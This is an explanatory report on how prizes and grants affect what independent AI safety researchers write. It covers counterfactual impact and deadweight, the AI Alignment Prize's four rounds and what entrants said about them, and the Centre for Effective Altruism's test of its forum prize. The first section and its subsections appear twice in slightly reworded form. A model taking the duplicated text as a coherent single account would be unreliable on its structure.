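# When prizes and grants change what independent AI safety researchers write

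## What does it mean for a payment to change whether work gets written?

AI safety is research that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. One branch, alignment, studies how to make these systems pursue the aims that people intend. Many safety researchers work at AI companies, universities or non-profit institutes. Independent researchers have no salaried research post, and work either full time on grants or part time alongside a job or studies. In the essay *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, from around 2021, a full-time independent researcher says that he set his own research agenda, expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and published most of his work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Others release code or write papers, mostly preprints, which they post online without waiting for peer review.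 Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the time it takes to write a paper deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon, so they often publish only a forum post.

Funders pay a grant before the work, to give the researcher time to do it. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that has made many small grants to individual AI safety researchers, is a main source of these grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, list 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, not all of them for AI safety, averaging about $37,000. Funders pay a prize after the work, once judges have read it. Some prizes invite entries in advance, as the AI Alignment Prize did. Retroactive funders wait longer, until the value of a finished piece is clear. The amounts also differ. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates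 that $1 million funds roughly ten person-years, so a $5,000 prize corresponds to about two and a half weeks of full-time research.

### With the payment and without it

The counterfactual impact of a payment is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Additional work is work that exists only because of the payment or the offer of it. Deadweight is money paid for work the author would have done anyway.

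These terms come from the appraisal of public spending. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for English housing and regeneration schemes, gives the example of a programme that provides 200 training places. A quarter would have existed anyway, so 50 places are deadweight and 150 are additional. The agency prefers that appraisers set out explicitly what would happen without the scheme, which it calls the reference case, rather than just deduct a percentage. To show why, it gives an example in which jobs in an area rise from 8,000 to 20,000 over ten years. If they would have reached 15,000 without the scheme, it added 5,000 jobs, not 12,000. If they would have fallen to 5,000, it added 15,000.

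Comparing a grantee's output before and after a grant has the same problem, because it doesn't show what the grantee would have written without the money. Suppose a researcher wrote four posts in the year before her grant and ten during it. If she was improving quickly and would have written eight anyway, the grant added two. If she was about to take an engineering job and would have written only one, it added nine.

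The UK Treasury's current appraisal guidance, *The Green Book* (2026), requires officials to include "business as usual" among the options they compare, and tells them to leave out sunk costs, which can no longer be recovered. It also treats a grant as an economic transfer, a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient. Deadweight therefore does not destroy value. When a prize goes to a post that would have been written anyway, the author gains the money and the funder loses the other work it could have bought.

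None of this lets us observe what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual reasoning*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that substantial doubt about this often remains even after the event. An author may not know whether she would have finished a draft without the payment.

### Changes other than existence

The narrowest test of whether a payment matters is whether the work would exist without it. The Center for Global Development distinguishes narrow and broad versions of this test for development finance institutions, public bodies that invest in poorer countries. On the narrow definition, an investment is additional if the project would not have happened without it, and the institution can then plausibly claim credit for everything that follows. On the broader definition, the institution only needs to have made the project better, but it can claim credit only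 for the improvement. The UK government (2023), in research on housing support, likewise counts activity that happens earlier or on a larger scale, as well as activity that would not have happened at all.

A payment can change research writing in several ways. A grant can move a paper's date from December to March. It can also improve the paper by paying for experiments that an author working in the evenings would have skipped. A contest with a set topic can change what an author writes about, and then the post she dropped should be counted too. Whether paid hours add to her total research time or only shift it between projects depends on her time budget. Judges who reward clear exposition can lead an author to turn a string of comments into an essay. A deadline can lead her to publish an idea that would otherwise have stayed in a notebook.

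Whether the author stays in the field is the hardest change to count. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a researcher's four-year attempt at independent work, nine months of it funded thanks to Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. He calls funding "the main requirement, because it enables everything else". This is one person's account, but if money does keep someone in research, its effect includes whatever that person writes for years afterwards, and a list of the works produced under the grant will miss nearly all of that writing.

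The sources this report considers reliable enough to use contain no count of how common the in-between cases are among independent AI safety researchers, but there is one for industrial research.

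## What does it mean for a payment to change whether work gets written?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. One branch, alignment research, aims to make these systems pursue the goals people intend. Many safety researchers hold posts at AI companies, universities or non-profit institutes. Independent researchers have no salaried research post, and work either full time on grants or part time alongside a job or studies. In the essay *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, from around 2021, a full-time independent researcher says that he set his own research agenda, expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and published most of his work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Others write papers or release code. The papers are often preprints, which researchers post online without waiting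 for peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that the time it takes to write even a preprint puts off safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon.

A grant pays for a researcher's time before the work is done. The donor-supported Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has made many small grants to individual AI safety researchers. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, report that it made 327 grants, averaging about $37,000, between January 2022 and April 2023, not all of them for AI safety. A prize pays after judges have read the finished work. Some prizes invite entries in advance, as the AI Alignment Prize did. In retroactive funding, the funder waits until the value of a finished piece is clear. Grants and prizes also differ in size. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million funds roughly ten person-years,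 and at that rate a $5,000 prize would fund about two and a half weeks of full-time research.

### With the payment and without it

The counterfactual impact of a payment is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Work is additional if it exists only because of the payment or the offer of it. Deadweight is money paid for work that the author would have done anyway.

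Much of this vocabulary comes from the appraisal of public spending. In an example from the Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for English housing and local growth schemes, a programme provides 200 training places, a quarter of which would have existed anyway, so 50 places are deadweight and 150 are additional. The agency prefers appraisers to set out explicitly what would happen without the scheme, which it calls the reference case, rather than simply deduct a percentage. It illustrates the reason with an area where jobs rise from 8,000 to 20,000 over ten years. If jobs would have reached 15,000 anyway, the scheme added only 5,000 of the 12,000 new jobs. If they would have fallen to 5,000 without the scheme, it added 15,000.

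Counting a grantee's output before and after a grant has the same problem. Suppose a researcher wrote four posts in the year before her grant and ten during it. If she was improving quickly and would have written eight without the money, the grant added two. If she was about to take an engineering job and would have written only one, the grant added nine, even though the before-and-after counts are the same.

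The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the current official guidance on appraisal, requires officials to include "business as usual" among the options they compare and to exclude sunk costs, which no later decision can change. It also treats a grant as an economic transfer, a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient. Deadweight, such as a prize for a post that would have been written anyway, therefore moves wealth rather than destroying it. The writer is richer by the amount of the prize, and the funder loses the other work that the money could have bought.

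Nobody can observe what a researcher would have written without the payment. *Counterfactual reasoning*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that substantial doubt about what would have happened often remains even after the event. Even the author may not know whether she would have finished a draft unpaid.

### Changes other than existence

The narrowest test of whether a payment mattered is whether the work would exist without it. The Center for Global Development distinguishes narrow and broader definitions of "additional" investment by development finance institutions, which are public bodies that invest in poorer countries. Under the narrow definition, an investment is additional if the project would not have happened without it, and the institution can then plausibly claim credit for everything that follows. Under the broader definition, the institution only has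 to have made the project better, but it can claim credit just for the improvement. In research on housing support, the UK government (2023) likewise counts activity that happens earlier or on a larger scale, as well as activity that would not have happened at all.

A payment can change research writing in more ways. A grant can move a paper's date from December to March, or raise its quality by paying for experiments that an author working in the evenings would have skipped. A contest with a set topic can change what an author writes about, in which case the post she dropped should be counted too. Whether paid hours add to a researcher's total or only move within it depends on how she budgets her time. Judges who reward clear exposition can change the form, so that a string of comments becomes an essay. A deadline can get an idea published that would otherwise have stayed in a notebook.

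The hardest effect to measure is whether a payment keeps the author in the field. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a researcher looks back on a four-year attempt at independent work, funded for nine months thanks to Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, and calls funding "the main requirement, because it enables everything else". This is one person's account, but if money does keep someone in research, its effect includes whatever that person writes for years afterwards, and a list of the works produced under the grant will miss nearly all of it.

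In-between cases can be common in industrial research. Falk (2004), in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D-Subsidies*, used a survey of Austrian firms that had applied to a federal research fund. Of 421 firms that the fund had turned down at least once, 22% went ahead with the project unchanged, 31% cancelled it, and 47% carried out a revised version. Among those that revised, 61% took longer, 60% worked on a smaller scale, 43% started later and 40% lowered their technical demands. Asking only whether each project went ahead would have missed these changes. The percentages do not transfer to independent researchers. A company can draw on other budgets, and the projects that the fund refused were perhaps weaker than those it backed. Firms with fewer than ten employees, the closest in the survey to a lone researcher, cancelled more often (39%) and went ahead unchanged less often (14%).

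Falk also asked firms that the fund had never refused what they would have done if it had. They expected to revise their plans more often than the refused firms actually had (57% against 47%), and to cancel or carry on as planned less often. The two groups contain different firms, so the gap may not be due only to wrong predictions. But Falk points out that recipients who want the support to continue have a reason to exaggerate its effect, while others may be reluctant to admit that they depend on it. Much the same applies to prize winners who say what they would have done without the prize.

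### What a head start is worth

If a payment only makes a work appear sooner, the payment's value depends on what would have happened in the meantime. In a hypothetical case, a prize leads an author to publish a post now instead of in six months, and another researcher will publish an equivalent result in two years. If the post is equally useful each month until then, the prize adds six months of use. It would have added 24 months if the post would otherwise never have appeared, so speeding up the post counts as a quarter of an additional work.

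The answer changes if the post will be useful for a fixed period after it appears, whenever that is. The same readers then get the same benefit half a year sooner, and the gain is only the value of having it earlier. With a discount rate *r* per year and a head start of *m* months, the gain as a share of the work's value is 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^(*m*/12), which is about 2% for six months at an assumed 4%. At the other extreme, a company or legislature may make a decision within those six months. If a paper is useful only for that decision, publishing it early gains its full value, because it would be worth nothing afterwards.

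Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) presents a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, then the charity's director of research, in which a discovery would generally still be made without a given piece of research, but later. Doing the research now frees the resources that would have been spent on it then. He assumed that useful knowledge grows with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount. The yearly benefit of a little extra research then fades at the rate at which the field's funding grows. At 3% growth, the total benefit is about 33 times the first year's (1 divided by 0.03). At 30% growth, a figure chosen here for illustration, it would be little more than three times the first year's. The model is rough, and its inputs are partly guesses about medicine, but it suggests that the benefit of extra research in a small field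 fades sooner if the field's funding is growing quickly.

Doing research earlier can also make it less valuable. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that work on a distant danger suffers from nearsightedness, because the researcher may pick the wrong problem or lack tools that people will later build. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Work that corrects a field's direction, trains people or attracts more of them benefits from being early, as does research with many stages that must be done in order. These were judgements rather than measurements, and Ord made them when surveyed experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. The case for waiting weakens as the expected time until human-level AI gets shorter.

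### The offer and the receipt

A payment can change behaviour both when it is offered and when it is received. The offer effect is the change caused by knowing that a prize or grant can be won, and it applies to everyone who hears of the offer, including people who enter and lose. The receipt effect is the change in recipients caused by getting the money or recognition.

A prize is paid after the winning essay is written, so only the offer of the prize can have caused the essay. Receiving the prize can affect what the winner writes next by providing money, confidence or contacts. For example, the LTFF paid for a retreat where winners of the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest, an alignment competition held in early 2022, could meet professional researchers. A surprise award for an old post cannot have influenced that post, although it may lead other authors to expect similar awards.

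A grant affects writing mainly by giving the recipient time to work, but the prospect of a grant can also prompt people to write. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* advises newcomers that the most likely way to get an LTFF grant is to write publicly online in a way that shows they understand the problem. Some forum posts may therefore exist because their authors hoped for a grant, even if they never got one. The essay's author had written on LessWrong and studied some of the relevant problems before he left his job in late 2018. He received his first grant in late 2019, so it can't explain those early posts, but hope of a grant or simple interest might.

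### Why winners and losers make a poor comparison

Comparing what winners and losers write afterwards doesn't isolate the receipt effect, because judges choose winners for being good. One reason Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, gave for funding the retreat was that the contest had presumably picked out people unusually able to contribute to alignment. Such people would probably have gone on to write more, and better, than the losers even without a prize.

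The gap between the groups is the sum of two quantities:

observed gap = effect of the award on the winners + gap that would have existed without any award

Suppose winners publish six posts in the following year and losers publish two. If the winners would have published five anyway, the award added only one post, and prior differences between the groups account for the other three posts in the four-post gap. More data of the same kind does not solve this selection problem.

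This selection problem is worse for grants, because funders return to people who have done well. Bergal and colleagues list LTFF grants to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner of $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, followed by an approved $220,000 for a year's stipend. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the last of these, was not much excited by Turner's research directions and recommended the money largely because the earlier work had been so good. Comparing Turner's later output with a rejected applicant's would credit the fund with producing ability that it had selected for. Such a comparison can also understate the effect of grants, if a funder favours applicants who have no other income and would otherwise have written little. Near-miss comparisons use applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff to try to find two groups that differ in little except the money.

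### The cost of an additional work

Once there is an estimate of how far the payment raised the chance that a work exists, the basic sum is short:

cost per additional work = money paid / (works paid for × rise in the probability that each exists)

Suppose a prize makes four awards totalling $20,000, and the organisers conclude that one in four winning works would not have existed without it. The prize then raised the probability of each work being written by 0.25 on average, which amounts to one additional work at a cost of $20,000. Dividing the money by the number of winners gives $5,000 per work rewarded, but three-quarters of that is deadweight, meaning it went to works that would have been written anyway. The cost per additional work is very sensitive to the organisers' estimate. It would be $10,000 if half of the works were additional, and $50,000 if one in ten were.

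A grant recipient may never finish the work, so a funder needs to estimate the chance of a finished paper both with and without the grant. For example, a hypothetical $30,000 grant that raises this chance from 50% to 80% costs $100,000 per additional paper. If another funder would have given the same sum, the increase may be close to zero.

The formula counts only whole works that received money, and both limits can affect the cost per additional work. If the prize in the example led two of the three deadweight winners to publish six months early, and each head start is worth a quarter of a work, the $20,000 bought one and a half works at about $13,300 each. If three of the losing entries were also written only because of the contest, then, leaving the head starts aside, the $20,000 bought four additional works and the cost falls back to $5,000 each, though the judges did not think three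 of the four were worth a prize.

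## What did entrants in the AI Alignment Prize say they would have done without it?

The cost of each additional work depends on how many of the works would have been written anyway. For the AI Alignment Prize, the main evidence is scattered remarks by entrants, onlookers and organisers in public comment threads.

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two LessWrong contributors, ran the prize from November 2017 to December 2018 with Paul Christiano's money. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for publicly posted work on alignment, to encourage "more and better work" on the problem. Between one and five winners would share the money, with at least $2,500 for the first, and Christiano would make the final decision. An entry could be any length, but it had to contain novel ideas and appear online for the first time between 3 November and 31 December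 2017, so older drafts were eligible if they had not been posted before. The organisers also welcomed people who worked on alignment professionally, telling one who wondered whether to enter, "We certainly don't want to exclude experts!"

### Four rounds

The response exceeded the organisers' hopes. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported over 40 entries, tripled the prize money to $15,000 and opened a second round. Entries then fell. After the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) guessed that two and a half months might be too short, so they kept the fourth round open until the end of the year. They also limited each person to one entry. The fourth round drew ten entries, and in January 2019 Mowshowitz and Slepnev named the last winners in *Announcement* and closed the prize.

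| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Awards | Money announced | Money paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 | under $375 |
| 2 | Jan–Mar 2018 | 37 | 5 | at least $10,000 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | Apr–Jun 2018 | 12 | 2 | at least $10,000 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | Jul–Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | at least $10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

These figures add up to 17 awards and $60,000. LessWrong's wiki page on the prize gives a total of $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds also add up to $60,000. A commenter in the closing discussion miscounted the awards as 16.

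People who entered the first round knew only about the $5,000, which comes to less than $125 per entry. The organisers decided to pay the other $10,000 after the deadline, so it cannot have caused any of those entries and could only raise hopes for later rounds. The announced money per entry rose from under $125 to $270, then $833, then $1,000, while the number of entries fell by three-quarters. Some of that rise is simply due to there being fewer entries. Still, people stayed away while the average odds improved, and in the last round four entries in ten won something. One commenter argued that better odds should bring people back until the numbers levelled off, but the prize ended before anyone could find out. The average may also be misleading, because an amateur who expected to compete against the same professionals every time had worse odds than entrants as a whole.

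The fall from more than 20 entries a month in the first round to fewer than two in the fourth is too large for differences between the counts to explain much of it. The third-round figure is the number of participants, not entries, and only the fourth round limited each person to one entry.

A few people won repeatedly. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, whom the organisers listed under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment non-profit, each had a part in three awards. Alexander Turner, then a student, won two. Those eight awards came to $38,000 of the $60,000.

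The rules also allowed entries that a round's offer could not have caused. The third round opened in April 2018 but accepted anything first posted since 1 January, provided the author had not already entered it. A post from February could therefore win third-round money, though any prize that prompted it would have been the second round's.

### Drafts that became posts

Garrabrant won the first round's top prize of $5,000 with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post that sorts the ways pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal can go wrong. In the comments on Mowshowitz and colleagues' post, a reader asked whether the winning pieces would have appeared without the prize and how much the money had motivated the winners. Garrabrant replied that he would probably not have finished his post without the prize, as it had been "20 percent written in my drafts folder for months".

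Evidence from the time of submission supports this recollection. When submitting, an entrant whose description fits *Goodhart Taxonomy* thanked the organisers for prompting a post "I have been putting off for a while". The entrant also pointed them to an older public post, so that they could measure only what was new since November. The older post had one category fewer, no names for the categories, fewer examples and nothing on how to reduce the problem. It is the closest thing to a reference case that anyone supplied for this prize. If it was the forerunner of *Goodhart Taxonomy*, readers would still have had the core idea without the prize, in a rougher form. The prize may have caused the finished post to be written, but it would then have added only the improvements over the older post.

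Garrabrant went further and said that the post had "jump started me writing publicly" and so led to the ones he had written since. When someone asked whether he was entering the second round, he offered four newer posts and let the judges choose among them, which suggests that he had not written any single one as his entry. His posts won him $4,000. If he was right, this may be the largest effect that anyone reported, though it would appear under the second round in a list of prizewinning works, not the first. However, the second round was already open when those posts came out, with twice the announced money, so it is hard to separate the effect of his new writing habit from that of the new offer.

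A researcher who had worked with Garrabrant to formalise part of the taxonomy entered the resulting paper in the second round. The researcher had planned a sequel but did not finish it by the deadline. If the prize caused the original post, it also deserves some credit for the paper.

For Kosoy, the prize mattered more to the form of her writing than to whether she finished it. Her essay *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* won $7,500 in the third round. When Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced that the prize was over, she wrote in the discussion that she would probably not have written the essay without it, "or at least, it would be significantly delayed". She is usually reluctant to publish anything that lacks non-trivial theorems, partly for reasons of motivation that she called entirely subjective, but an essay without them had seemed suitable for this prize. The organisers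 had praised the essay for explaining why she works on the problems she does, which theorems leave out. Looking back, Kosoy thought that writing it was the right decision regardless of the prize, so it seems that she lacked an occasion to write it more than payment for it.

Garrabrant and Kosoy already knew the subject, and the offer of a prize affected whether they wrote up their ideas for other people. An independent researcher may well have similar unpublished drafts. But a chance of winning $5,000 doesn't provide paid time to a researcher who lacks it, so these two cases apply best to work that is already far along.

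Some entrants who won nothing also credited the contest. One first-round entrant had been thinking about an idea for several months and wrote that the competition had prompted them to refine it and write it down. Another revived a blog after four years of inactivity because the rules asked for links rather than entries typed into the comments. This effect was small, and it came from the rules, not the size of the prize.

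### Deadlines, newcomers and people who did nothing different

One reader was studying the philosophical literature on reference (how words come to stand for things) and expected the result to qualify for the second round. They planned to "err on the side of rushing a little", and said this was the prize working as intended. When someone later urged them to hurry, they said the reading had not turned out to be useful and they had nothing to enter.

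One reader who had not entered said the prize had spurred them to put real effort into alignment for the first time. They did not fully understand why, but wrote, "I'm confident it's not about the money". They guessed that the prize showed amateurs that established researchers wanted to hear from them. The original announcement had made no impression on the reader, but the list of winners did, possibly because it included someone they had once argued with as an equal. They did not say what came of the effort, so this counts as a change in activity without any known writing.

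Another reader might have tried to submit something but had not realised that blog posts counted. One person replied to Kosoy's account that they had considered writing more to win the money but "didn't do any more (counterfactual) work". People like these seldom have a reason to speak up, and there may have been many of them.

The prize may have put some people off. One commenter suggested that about 30 newcomers, roughly the drop in entries from the first round to the last, had tried once and then got discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. The commenter had felt this way in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only motivation. Another said that entering had come to feel pointless because the winners were mostly established people who would have done their work anyway, and a third shared that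 impression. People who were put off entering may still have kept writing without submitting their work.

### Work that was already on its way

Tom Everitt, of the Australian National University and DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, of the same university, won the second round's top prize of $5,000. Their paper, *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners*, catalogues ways a learning system can end up pursuing something other than what its designers wanted. A commenter did not see the point of rewarding an "already-in-the-works 67 page paper" that happened to come out during the contest. The paper's length makes it plausible that it was already under way, because the round lasted only eleven weeks. But the commenter gave no other evidence, and Everitt, who joined the discussion to thank the organisers, did not address the point.

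Even if the first version of the paper would have been the same without the $5,000, the award may have improved the next one. A reader posted section-by-section notes on the winning paper, and Everitt promised to update the draft within a few weeks. He also wrote that the recognition mattered more than the money, and attributed the same view to John Maxwell, a first-round winner. This effect of receiving the prize came through attention, which the organisers could have given without prize money.

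There is weaker evidence of the same kind from two first-round winners. Caspar Oesterheld introduced his entry on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, by saying that the organisers had not listed the subject but he guessed it didn't hurt to try. Someone choosing a topic to win the prize would more likely have picked a listed one. Alex Mennen traced one of his two winning ideas to a summer programme in 2017, months before the prize existed, though he may still have needed a reason to write it up, as Garrabrant did.

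### Did every winner already have time and support?

In the closing discussion, a commenter who worked on LessWrong wrote that, as far as they could see, every winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention. The commenter had not entered because anything likely to win would have taken about a month of work, and their job did not leave them enough time.

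Turner replied that he was a counterexample. During the third round he was researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework. In his spare time he developed his idea of whitelisting, which allows a system to cause only the side effects on an approved list. He had no research funding during the school year and spent some of his time as a teaching assistant. He estimated that he worked on the idea for 5 to 10 hours a week over a few months, and spent more time thinking about it on walks, in the shower and in boring classes. He had the core idea within an hour of first thinking about *Concrete Problems*, a well-known list of open questions in AI safety. A second post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, answered another researcher's objection to whitelisting and took him about 13 hours. The two posts shared a $2,500 award.

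So the claim was too strong. But Turner had described his hours, which don't show why he did the work. He had developed whitelisting for his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and then extended it as the final project for a statistics course. Either the application or the course would have been reason enough to do the work without a prize. The application may have been worth far more to him than $2,500, and CHAI (2019) called him a former intern in its notice of his win in the fourth round. He did not say whether he would have turned the material into LessWrong posts without the prize.

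Turner's case and Garrabrant's contradict the assumption behind the exchange, that prize money is wasted on people who have support and well spent on those who don't. Garrabrant had a research post and said the prize changed what he published. Turner had no research funding, but he had other reasons to do the research for which he won. A funder who restricted a prize to unsupported entrants would exclude Garrabrant and could still pay Turner for work already under way.

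The organisers listed the winners' affiliations for the first two rounds and marked Maxwell, Mennen and Alex Zhu as unaffiliated. These three received three of the 11 awards and $5,000 of the $30,000, so most of the money in those rounds went to people who were not independent researchers. The list doesn't show how many winners had time to spare, because an unaffiliated person may have savings, a grant or a job in another field.

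### Why the prize ended

Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but that participation had slowed from round to round and the prize was not worth continuing in its current form. In the comments, Slepnev said he had suggested cancelling it and the others had agreed. His main reason was that "it's not fun to work on a project without growth". He believed novelty had drawn people to the early rounds, and he had no good ideas for bringing them back.

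He also doubted that the money was enough of an incentive, writing that "Nobody will do good AI safety work just for a chance at 5K dollars". He thought prestige attracted entrants more than money did, but each fall in entries lowered the prestige, which would lower entries again. Ten times the money might bring the number of entries back up, but he expected most of the new ones to be bad. The LessWrong wiki page lists the lack of prestige and the organisers' time as the two bottlenecks.

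Slepnev's doubt about the money is consistent with the testimony. Garrabrant said that the prize got a stalled draft moving, and Kosoy said that it made an unusual format feel acceptable, but neither singled out the money. Slepnev ended the prize because the contest was shrinking, and he did not cite any finding that it had paid for work that would have been written anyway. A shrinking contest can still cause a good share of its entries, so the closure is weak evidence about counterfactual impact in either direction.

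Some people still planned to enter when the prize ended. One had missed the previous deadline with an unfinished entry and was looking forward to the next round. A PhD student had hoped that recognition and a little money would help to get future work "out the door". Checking what those two later published would have been a small test of the prize's effect, but nobody seems to have done it.

Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons he had learned, and asked readers to pester him if he had not done so within a month. Readers reminded him more than once. Someone later looked through his posts since January, couldn't find the write-up and asked whether it had ever come out. Nobody answered, and it seems he never published it.

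### How far the testimony can be trusted

When a reader asked whether the winning pieces would have existed without the prize, only Garrabrant answered, out of six winners in the first round. The other five's silence doesn't show that the prize had no effect on them. But in a thread full of thanks, it was easier to tell the hosts that the prize had prompted a piece than that it had made no difference, so volunteered answers probably make the prize look more effective than it was.

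Timing also matters, because people who hope for more money have a motive to exaggerate, as Falk described. Garrabrant gave his account while the second round was open, and then entered it. Kosoy gave hers after the organisers had announced the end of the prize, when she had little to gain from flattery, so her motives are less suspect. Garrabrant's account has better outside support, though, provided the older post was his.

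The complaint about the 67-page paper started an argument over whether prizes should reward only work that wouldn't have been done without them. One person who replied, presumably Christiano, since he described the prize money as his own, wrote that such a rule would require every winner to make it seem plausible that the prize had mattered. He already wished there were less implicit pressure to do that. Entrants may also feel pressure to understate the prize's influence, because it can be embarrassing, among people who think alignment is very important, to admit that a few thousand dollars made the difference. Nearly everyone who discussed their motives played the money down.

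It is also hard for people to know how a prize affected them. Garrabrant wrote "probably", Kosoy could not say whether the essay would otherwise have come much later or never, and the newly active reader could not explain the change. These answers are hard to turn into a probability. They also cover at most half of the comparison, since nobody asked the winners what they would have done with the time instead. If Kosoy would have spent it proving a theorem, the essay took the place of that theorem.

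One entrant, who thought their own experience might not be typical, suggested surveying all the applicants. The organisers had asked entrants for email addresses to send feedback, so they could easily have run a survey, but they do not appear to have done so.

Without a survey, the cost of each additional work can only be estimated as a range. If *Goodhart Taxonomy* and Kosoy's agenda were the only two works that would not otherwise have existed, the prize paid $30,000 for each, against an average award of about $3,500. If Kosoy would have published six months later anyway, and that head start counts as a quarter of a work, the figure rises to $48,000. If both works count in full and the contest also prompted ten of the 80 or so unrewarded entries, the cost falls to $5,000 for each of 12 works, though the judges passed over ten of them. Counting Garrabrant's later posts would lower the cost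 further, and including the value of the organisers' time would raise it.

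## Do prizes and awards lead people to write more overall?

Asking entrants about single pieces doesn't show whether a prize makes people write more overall, since a winner may drop one post to finish another. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) looked for such an effect on the EA Forum, a discussion site it ran about how to do the most good, where AI safety is one subject among many. For three years, usually every month, CEA awarded prizes to the three to five posts that a small panel of judges liked best, hoping to encourage more posts like them. In 2021 it compared how often the winning writers posted before and after an award, found no increase, and ended the prize.

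### Counting posts before and after an award

For each prize, CEA calculated the winner's average gap between posts in the six months before the announcement and in the six months after it, then divided the second figure by the first. An author who went from a post every 40 days to one every 30 would score 0.75, and any score below 1 means that the author sped up. Posting habits also change for other reasons, so CEA made the same calculation for a control group. It took every post with more than 50 karma, the forum's voting score, by an author who had never won, and assigned each an imaginary prize. A post from April 2021, for example, got an imaginary announcement on 29 July. The winners' scores were not lower than the control group's, as they should have been if real awards made people write more.

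The control group had to consist of successful posts because an author who has just written something unusually good may well be in an unusually productive spell, and will probably slow down afterwards with or without a prize. Comparing winners only with their own past could therefore make a helpful prize look useless. People who wrote high-karma posts had also had a peak, but perhaps a lower one, because the judges picked only a handful of posts a month. Suppose that, without an award, winners' gaps between posts would have grown by 20% and the control group's by 10%. If the award held the winners' increase to 10%, it would have helped, but CEA would have seen no difference. The error could also run the other way if judges tended to pick committed authors who would have kept writing anyway.

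A larger problem is that the prize was on offer to both groups throughout. If the chance of winning had led everyone to write twice as much, they would have done so both before and after each announcement, and every score would have stayed the same. CEA's comparison can therefore detect only the effect of receiving a prize, which CEA called perhaps the most plausible way for the prize to work. This surprised a commenter who had both won the prize and judged it, because knowing about the prize had led them to put more work into a post before they won. They added that winners might even try less hard afterwards if they suspected that the judges wanted to spread the awards around, though they thought this effect would be very small.

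Someone else in the discussion had the opposite experience. They regularly met people who hesitated to post, and could not recall one who became keener on hearing about the prize. They could think of people who were more willing to post after winning it or receiving other recognition, and guessed that feeling like an impostor held people back more than a lack of money did. If they are right, CEA looked for the right effect, but it would appear mainly in whether hesitant authors posted again at all.

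CEA's measure, the gap between posts, is poorly suited to detecting whether awards lead people to write more. A gap needs two posts, so an author who published one post before an award and one after it has no gap in either period. In describing its method, CEA does not explain how it handled such authors, though awards may have mattered most to them. Repeat winners are also a problem because each of their prizes counts separately. If someone won in January and April, their posts from February and March fall after the first award and before the second, so any boost from the first would make the second look less effective. The sample was also small. Three to five awards a month over three years makes at most about 180, and CEA gave no margin of error in its write-up, so the result is compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

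The frequency of posts also doesn't measure their quality. One commenter suggested that winners might feel they had set a standard and post less often but more thoughtfully, which the commenter would welcome. Another said that when they were writing a post they believed was eligible, the prize made them want it to be as good as possible, and so made them less likely to publish, because better writing takes longer. A prize that worked as intended could thus lengthen the gaps between posts. A reader proposed using the judges' past votes to see whether the best posts had improved, but CEA replied that the judges had a roughly fixed number of votes, so the totals would be similar regardless of quality.

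### What forum users said about the prize

CEA also had interviews and surveys, which can at least cover the offer effect. Few winners had told CEA that the prize made them want to write more, even when it asked them directly, and its surveys had not found many users who spent more time writing because they might win. A staff member who had interviewed dozens of users and surveyed hundreds more thought the prize had inspired some people to write, but not very many. He had focused his interviews on people CEA especially wanted more posts from. When CEA (2021) announced the last winners, it wrote that the prize's impact was hard to determine, but that it did not seem to be a strong incentive "for most authors".

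Surveying authors in general may miss a prize's effect on the few who could win it. Before CEA ran its test, a forum user pointed out that few users will ever write a prizewinning post, and that the prize could be worthwhile if it even partly motivated those few. If 20 of 1,000 surveyed users were capable of winning, a finding that only 2% cared about the prize would be consistent with all 20 caring about it. The organiser agreed that he should survey past winners, though he expected them to overstate the prize's influence.

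One author's later comment suggests that people can also understate a prize's effect on their writing. The author had told CEA that the prize did not motivate them to write more or better, but later wrote, "in retrospect I think this is just false". They said that hoping to win felt arrogant, so it was tempting to deny the hope even to themselves. The author expected other people to be similar, but the next commenter said that they were not. Entrants to the AI Alignment Prize had also played down the importance of the money.

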